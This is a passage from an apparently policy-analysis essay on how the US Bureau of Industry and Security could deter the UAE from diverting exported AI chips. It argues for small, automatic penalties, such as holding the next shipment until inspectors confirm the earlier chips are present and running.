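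Doubt about enforcement quickly weakens a threat. Suppose that ignoring a breach is worth $100 million to a government, and that it sees only a one-in-ten chance that Washington will discover the breach and act. The threatened penalty would have to cost it more than $1 billion to deter it. But the larger the penalty, the less Washington will want to impose it on an ally.

The United States and the UAE deal with each other repeatedly, so neither has to end the relationship to show displeasure. The UAE will want new chips every year or two, and the United States will want Emirati investment and cooperation. A small penalty that almost always follows a breach can deter better than a huge one that will probably never be imposed. For example, if BIS delays one shipment by 60 days whenever an inspector is refused entry, the UAE loses something each time, and both sides can return to normal once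 the inspector gets in.

Repeated dealings also restrain the United States. If BIS stopped shipments without evidence or kept changing its conditions, the buyer's government would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to look for chips elsewhere.

This reply is convincing for visible breaches, such as a refused inspection, but less so for hidden ones. When both governments profit from continuing the exports, neither may want to look closely. An official in Washington who suspects that chips have been diverted can avoid a quarrel with an ally by doing nothing and leaving the problem to a successor.

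BIS can reduce that temptation by making the pause automatic. The next instalment would stay in the United States until inspectors had signed a report that the earlier chips were present and running. Nobody would have to propose punishing an ally, and anyone who wanted to release the chips without the report would have to do so under their own name. In return, BIS should promise to release the instalment promptly after a clean report, so that the buyer's government gains from letting the inspectors in.
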